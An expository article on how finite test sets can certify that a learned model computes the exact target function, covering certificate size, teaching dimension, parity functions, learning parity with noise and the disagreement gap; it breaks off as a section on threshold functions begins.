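# Combinatorial certification of learned models: when a finite set of tests can guarantee zero error

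## What it means to certify that a model makes no errors

A combinatorial certificate is a finite set of inputs with their correct answers, chosen so that the correct function is the only one in a stated class that gives all of those answers. If a model computes a function in that class and gets every input in the set right, it is also right on every input outside the set. The idea comes from computational learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, where it developed around 1990 as part of a theory of teaching. It matters for neural networks because developers now train them on tasks such as arithmetic, where every question has one correct answer and a test set can cover only a small fraction of the questions.

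Suppose a developer has trained a network to compare two 32-bit numbers and answer whether the first is at least as large as the second. The network has passed every test so far, but there are 2^64 possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10^19, and running them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly six centuries. Random testing can miss even a mistake that affects billions of inputs. If the network computes "strictly larger" instead, it fails on every pair of equal numbers, which is more than four billion inputs, but ten thousand random tests have only about one chance in 430,000 of hitting such a pair. A single test that compares a number with itself would expose this mistake. Passing that test proves the network correct only if "strictly larger" is the one mistake it could be making, and most of the difficulty of the subject is in establishing which mistakes are possible.

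### The definitions

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, state the definition in a form that suits trained models. It starts from a finite set X of possible inputs. The target f is the function that the model should compute, with one correct answer for every input. The hypothesis class H is the set of functions among which one assumes the model's function to lie, and it contains the target. Now pick some inputs, call the set of them S, and label each with the target's answer. The version space is whatever part of the class still fits:

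VS(S) = { h in H : h(x) = f(x) for every x in S }

The set S is a certificate for f in H if every function left in the version space agrees with f on the whole of X. The certificate size, written cert(f, H), is the smallest number of inputs in any certificate. It always exists because X itself is a certificate, although using X requires testing every input.

The definition concerns only behaviour. Two networks with different weights count as the same function if they give the same answer on every input, since no test of their answers could tell them apart. The number of tests needed, cert(f, H), depends on both the function f and the set H of functions the model might be computing. We can't say how many tests it takes to certify a comparison function or an adder until we specify H.

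The model enters the argument through the class assumption, a separate premise that the model's input-output function belongs to H, and does not appear in the formula.

### Eight functions on three bits

A parity function computes whether the number of ones in a chosen subset of the input bits is odd. Three bits have eight subsets, including the empty one, so there are eight parity functions on three bits. The table shows the output of each function on four inputs.

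| Bits chosen | 100 | 010 | 001 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the target is the parity of bits 1 and 3. Its output on 100 is 1, which rules out the four functions that ignore bit 1. Its output on 010 is 0, which rules out the two remaining functions that use bit 2. Its output on 001 is 1, which rules out the function that uses only bit 1. Only the target remains, so the outputs on the five untested inputs are determined: 0 on 000, 1 on 110, 0 on 101, 1 on 011 and 0 on 111. The same three inputs work for any of the eight targets, because each output shows whether the function uses the corresponding bit. With n bits, n such inputs are enough.

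Two inputs are never enough. They allow at most four patterns of answers, so at least two of the eight functions must agree on both inputs. The exclusive-or of those two functions, which answers 1 exactly where they differ, is a parity function that is not constantly zero but answers 0 on both inputs. Its exclusive-or with the target is a different parity function that the two tests cannot separate from the target. The certificate size is therefore 3 for every target in the class. However, some sets of three inputs are not enough. The answers on 100 and 010 determine the answer on 110, so testing these three inputs leaves two candidates.

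If the target and the three tests stay the same but the function need not be a parity, the tests leave 32 of the 256 functions from three bits to one. One of these agrees with the target everywhere except on 111, where it outputs 1. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis call such a function a deceiver, meaning that it passes the tests but differs from the target on some inputs. When all 256 functions are possible, the only certificate is the full list of eight inputs, because some deceiver could differ from the target on any input left out.

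### From teaching to testing

The early papers framed the problem as teaching rather than testing. In *Teachability in Computational Learning* (technical report 1990, journal article 1991), Shinohara and Miyano described a teacher who chooses a small set of good examples, called a key. A class is teachable by examples if every function in it has a key whose size is at most polynomial in the input length. In *On Exact Specification by Examples* (1992), Anthony, Brightwell and colleagues called the size of the smallest such set the specification number, and studied it for functions that compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a cut-off.

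Later work mostly uses the teaching dimension, a measure from *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992; journal version 1995). The teaching dimension of a class is the largest certificate size among its targets, which is the number of examples the worst target needs. For the eight parity functions, it is 3.

All of these definitions require the examples to work for every learner whose guess fits them. Goldman and Kearns explain that otherwise the teacher and learner could agree on a code beforehand, and the teacher could identify the target through the choice of inputs alone, which would make the measure meaningless. The requirement also makes the definitions useful for testing, because a tester does not know which function in the class the model computes and so needs tests that exclude every wrong one.

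### Small average error and no error

The more familiar guarantee in machine learning, Leslie Valiant's 1984 criterion of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, is weaker and probabilistic. Inputs come at random from some distribution, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the learning method must name a function that disagrees with the target on a random input with probability at most ε. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) compared this criterion with exact identification, which requires the method to stop and name one function that equals the target.

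If a model passes every test in a random test set, that supports a PAC-style claim about its error rate. A model with an error rate above ε has a chance below (1 − ε)^m of passing m independent random tests. With ten thousand tests and ε at one in a thousand, that chance is less than one in 20,000, so a model that passes very probably errs on fewer than one input in a thousand. This is good enough for most purposes, but on the 2^64 inputs of the comparison task it still allows up to about 18 quadrillion wrong answers. The bound also holds only for the distribution the tests were drawn from, so it may not apply if users send other inputs.

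Some learning methods rely on equivalence queries, in which the learner asks whether a proposed function equals the target and receives a counterexample if it does not. A human expert may well be unable to answer such a query, so Angluin suggested random testing as a practical substitute. She showed that, with this substitution, a method that would have identified the target exactly achieves the PAC standard instead. Romanik (1992), in *Approximate Testing and Learnability*, defined an intermediate notion in which a finite test set must distinguish the target only from functions that differ from it by more than a set error bound.

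In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training has the wrong objective for deductive reasoning because it aims to minimise expected loss, the average penalty over inputs from one distribution. They instead define exact learning by the worst-case loss, the largest penalty on any single input. If each input has one correct answer and the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst-case loss is 0 when the model equals the target and 1 otherwise. The worst-case loss also equals the largest expected loss over all distributions of inputs, because a distribution may put all its weight on one input that the model gets wrong.

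Their example compares "at least as large" with "strictly larger". Both functions are simple and output yes on about half of all inputs, but telling them apart takes on the order of 2^32 examples drawn uniformly at random from the whole domain. They also give a starker example, in which one function on d bits outputs 0 everywhere and another outputs 0 everywhere except on the all-zeros string. Both are linear classifiers, meaning that each can be computed by a weighted sum with a cut-off. For linear classifiers, roughly d² random examples are enough to bring the average error below 1/d, but telling these two apart takes on the order of 2^d. At d = 100, the first number is about ten thousand and the second is about 10^30. If the class contains only these two functions, the certificate size is 1, because testing the all-zeros string distinguishes them.

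How much exactness to demand is debatable. György and colleagues demand it only for tasks with clear rules, and they concede that it makes no sense for image or speech recognition, where only data define the right answer. They also acknowledge that in practice nobody strictly needs correct behaviour in every novel situation. They argue for exactness because the developer of a general-purpose system does not know what inputs it will receive, and so has no single distribution over which to average the error.

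### Four questions to keep apart

Four questions are easy to confuse here: whether a small certificate exists for this target in this class, whether anyone can find it, whether training reaches the target, and whether the class assumption holds. A favourable answer to one does not settle any of the others.

Whether a short certificate exists is a purely combinatorial question, and a function may lack one even when its class can be learned approximately from few random examples. Goldman and Kearns consider a class containing the function that returns yes on every input and the functions that return no on exactly one input. Each function with an exception has a certificate of size 1, consisting of that exceptional input. Certifying the function that always returns yes requires testing every input in the domain, since any untested input might be the exception. Yet the class has a Vapnik–Chervonenkis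 dimension, the usual measure of how many random examples are needed for learning, of only 1, which is about as low as it can be. Shinohara and Miyano independently built a similar class and concluded that a class can be learnable in the PAC sense without being teachable by examples.

Finding a smallest certificate is a covering problem. Each input covers the functions it would rule out, and a certificate is a set of inputs that together cover every function in the class except the target. Shinohara and Miyano proved that deciding, in general, whether a key of a given size exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves all cases in reasonable time. However, the greedy method, which always picks the input that rules out the most remaining functions, gives a certificate longer than the smallest by at most a logarithmic factor. A more serious problem is that the greedy method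 works through an explicit list of the functions in the class, which could not be written down for anything like a neural network. Goldman and Kearns posed as an open question how hard the problem becomes when the functions have short natural descriptions. Parity functions avoid the problem because the inputs 100, 010 and 001 can be written down without a search.

A certificate constrains every function that fits it, but it gives no procedure for producing such a function. One training method, the maximum-margin classifier, puts the boundary between yes and no as far as possible from the examples on both sides. György and colleagues prove that, for any linear classifier on d bits, this method recovers the target exactly from some training set of at most 2d + 2 examples. They expect an ordinary multilayer neural network trained on the same few examples to do very poorly. Conversely, a network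 trained on plenty of ordinary data may match the target exactly even though nobody has a feasible set of tests that would prove it.

The guarantee holds only if the model belongs to the assumed class, and passing the tests may provide no evidence that it does. In the three-bit case, the answers on 100, 010 and 001 can form eight patterns, and each matches some parity function, so the answers would fit a parity function even if the model did not compute one. A fourth test, on 111, could refute the assumption, but confirming it against every alternative would require testing all eight inputs.

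A developer can make the assumption true by construction. For example, a program that has a parity formula built in and learns only which bits to use will compute a parity whatever it learns. For a neural network, the safe choice is the class of all functions the architecture can compute, but this can make the certificate much longer. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that in some classes of circuits, allowing one extra gate can increase a target's certificate size from polynomial to exponential in the number of input bits. They leave open whether training favours some functions so strongly that the class that matters in practice is much smaller than the architecture allows. That may well be true, but a tester who relies on the smaller class needs grounds for it beyond the model's passing the tests, such as the way its developers built it, its weights, or its answers to further questions.

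## Parity functions: n examples settle every input

A parity function on n bits is a dot product with a hidden vector. Let s be the string of n bits that has a 1 in each position the function uses and a 0 everywhere else. On an input x, the function multiplies the two strings position by position, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is odd:

f(x) = s·x = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ (mod 2)

Addition modulo 2 is exclusive-or, so 1 + 1 = 0, and any string added to itself gives all zeros. For example, the parity of bits 1 and 3 of a three-bit input has the hidden vector s = 101. Different hidden vectors give different functions, because if s and t differ in position i, their functions differ on the input whose only 1 is in position i. The class therefore has exactly 2^n members, and identifying the function means finding the n bits of s.

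### Each example is an equation

Each labelled example gives one linear equation in those unknowns. For instance, if the answer on 1011 is 1, then s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1. The standard way to learn parities, as Klivans and Servedio describe in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, is to collect such equations and solve them by Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to isolate the unknowns.

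How much a new example narrows the version space depends only on its input. If the input is a sum of earlier inputs, its answer must be the sum of their answers. Every remaining function already gives that answer, so the example rules out nothing. If the input is not such a sum, the example rules out exactly half of the remaining functions, because some vector v has dot product 0 with every earlier input and 1 with the new one. Adding v to a hidden vector keeps the earlier answers the same and flips the new one, so the remaining functions form pairs, and the new answer removes one function from each pair. *Learning Parities in the Mistake-Bound Model* (Buhrman, García-Soriano and Matsliah) lists a third outcome, in which the new equation contradicts the earlier ones and no function remains. That can't happen if the labels come from a parity function.

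The number of halvings is the rank of the set of inputs, which is the size of its largest subset in which no input is a sum of others. After examples of rank r, the version space has 2^(n − r) members. A set of inputs is therefore a certificate exactly when r = n, which means the inputs span the space, so that every n-bit string is a sum of some of them. This condition doesn't depend on the labels, so a set that certifies one parity certifies all 2^n of them. Since n inputs can span the space and fewer cannot, the certificate size is n for every target in the class. For example, 64 inputs that span the space of 64-bit strings are enough to determine a parity's value on all 2^64 of them.

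Here is a four-bit case, with the parity of bits 1, 3 and 4 as the target.

| Input | Answer | Equation | After elimination | Parities left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 | 8 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 | 4 |
| 1011 | 1 | s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 | s₄ = 1 | 2 |
| 0111 | 0 | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 | 0 = 0 | 2 |
| 1000 | 1 | s₁ = 1 | s₁ = 1 | 1 |

Adding the first two equations to the third cancels everything except s₄. The fourth equation cancels completely, because 0111 is the sum of 1100 and 1011, so the fourth test adds no information. Two candidates remain after four tests: the target and the parity of bits 2 and 4. Testing 1000 separates them, and working back through the equations gives s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0, s₃ = 1 and s₄ = 1. The other eleven inputs need no test, because their answers follow from these five. For example, 1111 is the sum of 0111 and 1000, whose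 answers are 0 and 1, so its answer must be 1.

Elimination takes little computation. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) notes that solving m equations in n unknowns takes on the order of mn² steps, which is about a billion for a thousand equations on a thousand bits. A neural network trained by gradient descent does not use this method, so it may fail to find a parity that elimination would find quickly.

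### Random inputs are nearly as good as chosen ones

The tester doesn't have to design the inputs. Suppose that n + k inputs come uniformly and independently at random. If they fail to span, there is some non-zero vector v whose dot product with every one of them is 0. For any particular v, a random input gives 0 with probability one half, so all n + k inputs give 0 with probability 2^(−(n + k)). There are 2^n − 1 non-zero vectors, and the chance that at least one of them has this property is at most the sum of their separate chances:

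(2^n − 1) × 2^(−(n + k)) < 2^(−k)

With 64-bit inputs, 84 random examples therefore fail to span with probability below one in a million. Exactly n random inputs span only about 29% of the time when n is large, but the number of extra examples needed for a given level of confidence does not grow with n. The tester can also compute the rank of the inputs after drawing them and add more if it is below n, so the final guarantee does not depend on chance.

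The argument needs inputs from the whole space. Suppose the last bit of every input in a data set is a check bit that makes the total number of ones even. All of these inputs have dot product 0 with the all-ones vector, so no amount of such data can distinguish the target from the parity that uses exactly the bits the target ignores. A model that learned this other parity would make no errors on the data but fail on every input with an odd number of ones.

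### Two different parities disagree on half of all inputs

The functions for two different hidden vectors s and t disagree on x exactly when (s + t)·x = 1. Since s + t is not zero, it has a 1 in some position i, so flipping bit i of x changes (s + t)·x. If we pair each input with the one that differs from it only in bit i, the two functions disagree on exactly one input in each pair, which is half of all inputs. In the four-bit example, the two candidates left after the fourth test agree on all four tests but disagree on 8 of the 16 possible inputs.

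The disagreement gap of a class is the smallest fraction of inputs on which two different functions in the class disagree. For parities it is one half, so a parity function with an error rate below one half has an error rate of zero. If a developer knew for certain that a model computed a parity, proving it right on 51% of all inputs would prove it right on all of them.

It also means that a handful of random tests can check a finished model. A model that computes a wrong parity passes each random test with probability one half, so it passes 20 with probability below one in a million, however many bits the input has. A certificate still needs n tests, and 20 tests leave at least 2^(n − 20) parities that fit. The 20 tests are strong evidence about one model because it was fixed before anyone drew them. That evidence disappears if the developer then trains on the tests or uses them to choose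 among models. A certificate still works in those cases because it rules out every wrong parity.

This guarantee assumes that the model computes a parity function. A model that matches the right parity on 99% of inputs and errs on the rest is not a parity, and it would pass 20 random tests about 82% of the time. Checking whether a model is close to some parity takes a different set of queries.

Few function classes have this jump from fairly good to perfect. Parities have it because flipping any bit that a parity uses always changes its output. Conjunctions, which output 1 when all of a chosen set of bits are 1, lack it because flipping a chosen bit changes the output only when the other chosen bits are all 1. With 20 bits, the conjunction of all 20 and the conjunction of the first 19 differ on only one of the 1,048,576 inputs.

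Counting also limits the size of a class with a gap of one half. Let N = 2^n be the number of inputs, and suppose a class has M functions, every two of which disagree on at least N/2 inputs. On any given input, at least half of the functions give the same answer. Let M′ ≥ M/2 be the number that agree on one such input. These functions form M′(M′ − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair disagrees on at least N/2 of the other N − 1 inputs. At most M′²/4 pairs can disagree on any one input, which happens when the functions split evenly. Therefore (N/2) · M′(M′ − 1)/2 ≤ (N − 1) · M′²/4, which gives M′ ≤ N and so M ≤ 2N = 2^(n + 1). The parities and their negations together reach this limit. Any larger class, including the set of functions that most neural network architectures can compute, must contain two functions that disagree on less than half of the inputs.

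Much larger classes can still have a gap of, say, one quarter, and in those an error rate below one quarter would imply zero error. So size alone doesn't explain why low error rarely implies zero error. The main reason is that most useful classes are flexible enough to contain both a function and a slightly altered copy of it.

### Parities that use only a few bits

If the tester also knows that the target uses at most k of the n bits, fewer tests are enough. Two such parities s and t agree on every test exactly when s + t has dot product 0 with every test. The sum s + t has at most 2k ones, and any vector with at most 2k ones is the sum of two vectors with at most k ones each. So a set of tests separates all the functions in the class exactly when no non-zero vector with at most 2k ones has dot product 0 with every test.

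This is a familiar condition in coding theory. If the tests are the rows of a matrix, the vectors that have dot product 0 with every row form a linear code, and the matrix is that code's parity-check matrix. The code's minimum distance is the smallest number of ones in any of its non-zero vectors. A single set of tests therefore certifies every parity on at most k bits exactly when it forms the parity-check matrix of a code with minimum distance above 2k. A code needs the same minimum distance to correct any k flipped bits in a message, and the hidden vector corresponds to the pattern of flips.

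With n = 7 and k = 1, the class has eight functions: the constant zero and the seven functions that copy one bit. Three inputs are enough:

- 0001111
- 0110011
- 1010101

Read from top to bottom, the columns are the numbers 1 to 7 in binary, so the three answers give the position, in binary, of the bit that the function copies. If it copies bit 5, the answers are 1, 0 and 1, and if it is constantly zero, they are 0, 0 and 0. The three inputs form the parity-check matrix of the Hamming code. The code's minimum distance is 3 because no column is zero and no two columns are equal. Two inputs could not distinguish all eight functions, for the same reason that they could not distinguish the eight parities on three bits.

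A tester who knows the target in advance needs fewer inputs. If the target copies bit 5, the input 0000100 is a certificate, because no other function in the class outputs 1 on it. If the target is constantly zero, 1111111 is a certificate. Every target in this class therefore has certificate size 1, although a set that works for all of them needs three inputs. For unrestricted parities, the certificate size equals the size of the smallest set that works for all targets, because whether a set of inputs is sufficient does not depend on the target.

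The saving grows with n. Bose-Chaudhuri-Hocquenghem (BCH) codes give 30 inputs that certify every parity on at most 3 of 1,023 bits. There are about 178 million such parities, so any set that certifies them all needs at least 28 inputs.

These codes also have fast methods for recovering the hidden vector from the answers. With random inputs, a number of examples proportional to k log n still determines the parity, but finding it is much harder. With so few examples, a great many parities fit, most of them using far more than k bits, and Gaussian elimination simply returns one that fits. Klivans and Servedio partly solve this by picking n^(1 − 1/k) of the variables at random and running elimination on those alone. The chosen variables include all the relevant ones about once in n attempts, so the running time stays polynomial, but the method needs about n^(1 − 1/k) log n examples. Buhrman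 and colleagues removed the logarithmic factor. They also describe Dan Spielman's method, which needs only about k log n examples but takes roughly n^(k/2) steps. In September 2026, *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still listed as open the closely related question of whether a polynomial-time method can find a fitting parity whose number of bits is comparable to the size of the smallest formula that fits.

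Evidence suggests that no fast method exists when the examples can be arbitrary. Bshouty and Haddad (2024), in *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning*, cite a proof that determining how many bits the parity uses then takes time that grows like n to a power proportional to k, up to a limit exponential in n. The proof assumes that 3-SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying lists of logical clauses, has no algorithm faster than exponential. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each claim that one of their AI models has disproved this assumption, and researchers are organising an independent review. If the claims hold up, the proof would no longer establish this lower bound, but that alone would not provide a fast algorithm for parities. A tester who already knows the target does not face this problem,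 because comparing answers is easy.

### What wrong labels do

So far every label has been correct. Suppose instead that each label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, where η is below one half. If A is the matrix whose rows are the inputs, the list of labels is no longer As but

b = As + e (mod 2)

where e has a 1 for each wrong label. Recovering s from A and b when the inputs are random is the problem of learning parity with noise, or LPN.

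In the four-bit example, suppose the label on 0111 is wrongly given as 1. Its equation then reduces to 0 = 1, so no parity fits, which reveals that something is wrong. If the label on 1000 is wrong instead, there is no contradiction, and elimination returns the parity of bits 2 and 4, which is wrong on half of all inputs.

Running the same elimination on more examples doesn't help, because adding equations also adds their errors. At a noise rate of η, the sum of w labels is wrong with probability (1 − (1 − 2η)^w)/2, a standard formula given in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). At a noise rate of 10%, a sum of 10 labels is wrong about 45% of the time and a sum of 50 is wrong almost exactly half the time, and elimination on a thousand bits adds hundreds of labels together.

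Bshouty and Haddad use the half-disagreement fact to show that the noisy labels still contain enough information to identify the target. On a random example, the right parity matches the noisy label with probability 1 − η, while every wrong parity matches it with probability 1/2. For a fixed noise rate, a number of examples proportional to n is therefore enough to distinguish the right parity from the wrong ones with high probability. But the obvious way to find it is to score all 2^n candidates.

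Repeating queries removes the difficulty if the tester can choose the inputs and the noise is independent each time. With 1,000 bits and 10% noise, querying each single-bit input 25 times and taking the majority answer would recover the whole hidden vector with probability above 99.9%. Repetition cannot correct an error that recurs every time, such as one from a faulty answer key or a deterministic network. The method is also unavailable in LPN, because the learner does not choose the inputs.

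When the noise is very low, the learner can pick n independent examples, solve for s as if all their labels were correct, and check the result against further examples. Each attempt succeeds with probability (1 − η)^n. For n = 1,000, this takes about 23,000 attempts on average at 1% noise, but more than 10^45 at 10% noise. The method runs in polynomial time when η is around (log n)/n. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) reports that no polynomial-time method is known at the slightly higher rate of (log² n)/n. In *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing*, Bogdanov, Chatterjee and colleagues give a method that runs in polynomial time at that rate for most sets of inputs, but it needs a stored string of advice that depends on the inputs and may take very long to compute.

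For a constant noise rate, the best known running time comes from Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2003), whose method reaches a useful equation by adding together far fewer examples. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) describes how it works. The method divides the n positions into ½ log n blocks of 2n/log n positions each and sorts the examples by their contents in the last block. Adding two examples that match there gives one that is all zeros in that block. Repeating this block by block eventually produces an input with a single 1, whose label is a noisy reading of one bit of s. Each round at most doubles the number of original examples in a sum, so the final sums contain at most about √n of them. Their labels are right slightly more often than wrong, and a majority vote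 over 2^(O(√n)) such readings recovers the bit.

To find enough matches in a block, the learner needs about as many examples as the block has possible contents, so the number of examples and the running time are both 2^(O(n/log n)). For n = 1,024 there are five blocks of about 205 positions, and 2^205 examples is far more than any computer could process, though far fewer than the 2^1024 candidates. The known methods are slower with fewer examples. Aggarwal and colleagues put the best running time at 2^(O(n/log log n)) when the number of examples is only slightly more than proportional to n.

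If the target uses only k bits, trying every set of k takes about n^k steps. Bshouty and Haddad report that the published methods lower the exponent to ck for some constant c below 1. Dachman-Soled, Gong and colleagues claim to reduce the exponent by more than a constant factor, using a subroutine from Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's method.

Cryptographers build encryption schemes on the assumption that LPN is hard, but nobody has proved it. Versions of the problem with worst-case inputs and enough noise are NP-hard, but this is little evidence that random inputs are hard. A reduction by Brakerski and colleagues connects worst-case and random inputs, but it shows hardness only for noise rates very close to one half, which is too noisy for public-key encryption. In June 2026 Aggarwal and colleagues extended the connection to much lower noise, including the rate of about 1/√n that one well-known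 public-key scheme needs. Their result assumes that two decoding problems, one for a code and one for its dual, are hard at the same time. They acknowledge that this assumption is non-standard and that, as far as they know, nobody has studied it independently. The main reason to believe that LPN is hard is still that people have tried to solve it efficiently since the 1990s without success.

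## Which properties of a function class keep certificates small

Every parity on n bits has a certificate of n inputs. Several features of the class could explain this: it contains only 2^n functions, the exclusive-or of any two members is another member, and any two members disagree on half of all inputs. Other classes have only some of these features, so comparing them shows how much each one contributes.

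### Class size

No function in a class of M functions needs a certificate of more than M − 1 inputs, because a tester who knows the target can pick, for each other function, an input on which that function differs from the target. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that every class of M functions contains at least one function with a certificate of at most log₂ M inputs, rounded up.

The proof works by repeated halving. Starting with the whole class, we pick any input on which two of the remaining functions disagree. Some of the functions output 0 on this input and the others output 1. We keep the smaller group and record the input with that group's output. Each step removes at least half of the remaining functions, so after at most log₂ M steps only one is left, and the recorded inputs are a certificate for it.

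This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs. A network with a million 16-bit weights can compute at most 2^16,000,000 functions, so at least one of them has a certificate of at most 16 million inputs, even if each input is thousands of bits long. But the procedure picks the answer at each step, which determines the function it ends on. A tester starts with a particular target, whose answers may put it in the larger group every time.

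That happens in Goldman and Kearns's class of single exceptions. Reversing the outputs gives the single-point class, which contains the all-zero function and, for each input, the function that outputs 1 on that input alone. Whichever input is tested first, the halving procedure keeps the one function that outputs 1 there and stops. It discards the all-zero function, which is always in the larger group and can be certified only by testing every input. With 10-bit inputs, that takes 1,024 tests, yet the average certificate size over the 1,025 functions is just under 2, so a small average does not rule out a large certificate for one function.

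The size of a class also sets a minimum on the number of tests its hardest target needs. A labelled set of k inputs can certify at most one function, and there are at most 2^(k(n + 1)) ways to choose k inputs of n bits and label them. If k inputs were enough for every target, the class could have no more than 2^(k(n + 1)) functions. So in any class of M functions, at least one function needs at least (log₂ M)/(n + 1) tests.

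### Linear structure

The argument for parities also applies to any class closed under exclusive-or. For any target, a set of tests is a certificate exactly when every function in the class other than the all-zero function outputs 1 on at least one test. If the class has 2^D functions, the smallest certificate for every target has exactly D tests.

Polynomials modulo 2 are the standard example beyond parities. A polynomial of degree at most d is an exclusive-or of terms, each of which is the constant 1 or a product of at most d different input bits. For example, 1 + x₃ + x₃x₇ has degree 2. With 10 bits and degree at most 2, there are 56 possible terms, made up of the constant, 10 single bits and 45 products of two bits. The class therefore has 2^56 functions, about 7 × 10^16, and some set of 56 of the 1,024 possible inputs is enough to certify any of them.

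The inputs with at most two ones form such a certificate. A product of bits equals 1 only if all of its bits are 1, so most terms disappear on these inputs:

- On the all-zeros input, the output is the constant term c.
- On the input whose only 1 is in position i, the output is c + cᵢ, where cᵢ is 1 if the polynomial contains xᵢ.
- On the input with ones in positions i and j, the output is c + cᵢ + cⱼ + cᵢⱼ, where cᵢⱼ is 1 if the polynomial contains xᵢxⱼ.

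The tester can solve for the coefficients in order of increasing degree. Suppose the polynomial outputs 1 on the all-zeros input, 0 when only bit 3 is 1, 1 when only bit 7 is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The constant term is then 1, the coefficient of x₃ is 1, the coefficient of x₇ is 0, and the coefficient of x₃x₇ is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 1 (mod 2). The same calculation works for a polynomial of any degree d, using the inputs with at most d ones.

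Removing functions from a class can never make a certificate larger, so these 56 inputs also work for any class inside the quadratic polynomials. The functions that depend on at most two of the ten bits form one such class, because any function of two bits is a polynomial of degree at most 2. The decision trees that read at most two bits on each input form another. Neither class is closed under exclusive-or, but both are contained in the quadratic polynomials, which are.

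The method needs more tests as the degree rises. For 10-bit inputs, a certificate has 176 inputs at degree 3 and 638 at degree 5. At degree 10 the class contains every function, so the certificate must include all 1,024 inputs. A function that outputs 1 on exactly one input has degree 10, because it is a product of ten factors, each equal to xᵢ or 1 + xᵢ. The single-point class therefore isn't contained in any of the lower-degree polynomial classes.

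### The disagreement gap

The gap determines how well random tests work. If any two functions in the class disagree on at least a fraction γ of all inputs, a particular wrong function passes t independent random tests with probability at most (1 − γ)^t, which is below e^(−γt). The chance that any of the M functions wrongly passes is at most M times this. So the tests form a certificate with probability at least 1 − δ if

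t ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / γ

For quadratic polynomials the gap is one quarter. A non-zero polynomial of degree d that depends on a bit x can be written as g + xh, where neither g nor h contains x. Wherever h is 1, changing x changes the output, so the polynomial outputs 1 for one of the two values of x. It therefore outputs 1 on at least half as many inputs as h, which has degree at most d − 1. Repeating this argument at most d times leaves a non-zero constant, so the original polynomial outputs 1 on at least a fraction 2^(−d) of inputs. Two different polynomials of degree at most d disagree wherever their exclusive-or is 1, which is at least that fraction of inputs. On 64-bit inputs, a quadratic polynomial has 2,081 possible terms, and about 5,800 random inputs form a certificate with probability above 99.9999%, while a tester who chooses the inputs needs 2,081.

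A large gap also guarantees a small certificate when the tester chooses the inputs. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis define an approximate certificate as a set of inputs that ensures every passing function errs on at most a fraction ε of all inputs, and they note that on the order of (log M)/ε inputs are enough. If each remaining bad function errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs, some single input must reveal errors in more than a fraction ε of those functions. Repeatedly testing such an input shrinks the list geometrically. If ε is smaller than the gap, a function with an error rate of at most ε has no errors, so the approximate certificate is exact.

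György and colleagues prove a lower bound for random examples. If a learner sees fewer than 1/(2γ) of them, there is at least one target in the class that it fails to identify with probability at least 1/4. The proof considers the two closest functions, which disagree on a random example with probability γ. The chance that they agree on all t examples is (1 − γ)^t, which is at least 1 − tγ and so above one half when t < 1/(2γ). When they do agree on every example, the learner receives the same data whichever function produced the labels, so its answer is wrong for at least one of them. The two failure probabilities therefore add up to at least one half, and the larger is at least one quarter. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about log M.

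Their example of comparing two m-bit numbers shows that this bound can be very large even for an ordinary task, because "at least" and "greater than" disagree on only a fraction 2^(−m) of pairs. For m = 32, the theorem gives a minimum of 2^31 examples, about 2.1 billion. A 95% chance of catching a model that computes the wrong one requires 2^32 × ln 20 random tests, about 12.9 billion. Reducing the chance of a miss to one in a million takes 59 billion tests, or nearly two years at a thousand tests a second. For 64-bit numbers, that one-in-a-million chance requires about 2.5 × 10^20 tests, or about 8,000 years at a billion a second.

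The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, as long as the gap is measured under the same distribution. György and colleagues stress that covering the whole input space is not enough, since the uniform distribution gives every pair of numbers a chance of appearing and still fails. A tester who suspects this mistake is much more likely to catch it by using the same number on both sides in half of the tests. The two functions then disagree on at least half of the tests, and the chance that 20 tests all miss the error is below one in a million.

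The single-point class has a gap of at most 2^(−n) under every distribution. The all-zero function and the function that outputs 1 only on x differ only on x, so the probability that they disagree is the probability of x, and at least one of the 2^n inputs has probability 2^(−n) or less. In general, a distribution with a large gap exists only if a fairly small set of tests can separate all the functions in the class. Conversely, if k inputs separate them all, drawing uniformly from those k inputs gives a gap of at least 1/k.

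A class can have a tiny gap under the uniform distribution and still have small certificates. Conjunctions are an example. Their gap is tiny because two of them can differ on a single input. Suppose the inputs have 64 bits and a tester wants to certify the conjunction of some chosen bits against all other such conjunctions. One test sets only the chosen bits to 1, and the answer 1 shows that the function uses no other bits. Then, for each chosen bit, a test sets that bit to 0 and all the others to 1, and the answer 0 shows that the function uses that bit. If the function uses all 64 bits, the tester can skip the first test, so 64 tests are always enough.

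### Threshold functions

A threshold function is a linear classifier on bits that outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the bits reaches a cut-off, and 0 otherwise. Both comparison functions are threshold functions because a − b is a weighted sum of the bits of a and b, with positive weights for the bits of a and negative weights for the bits of b.

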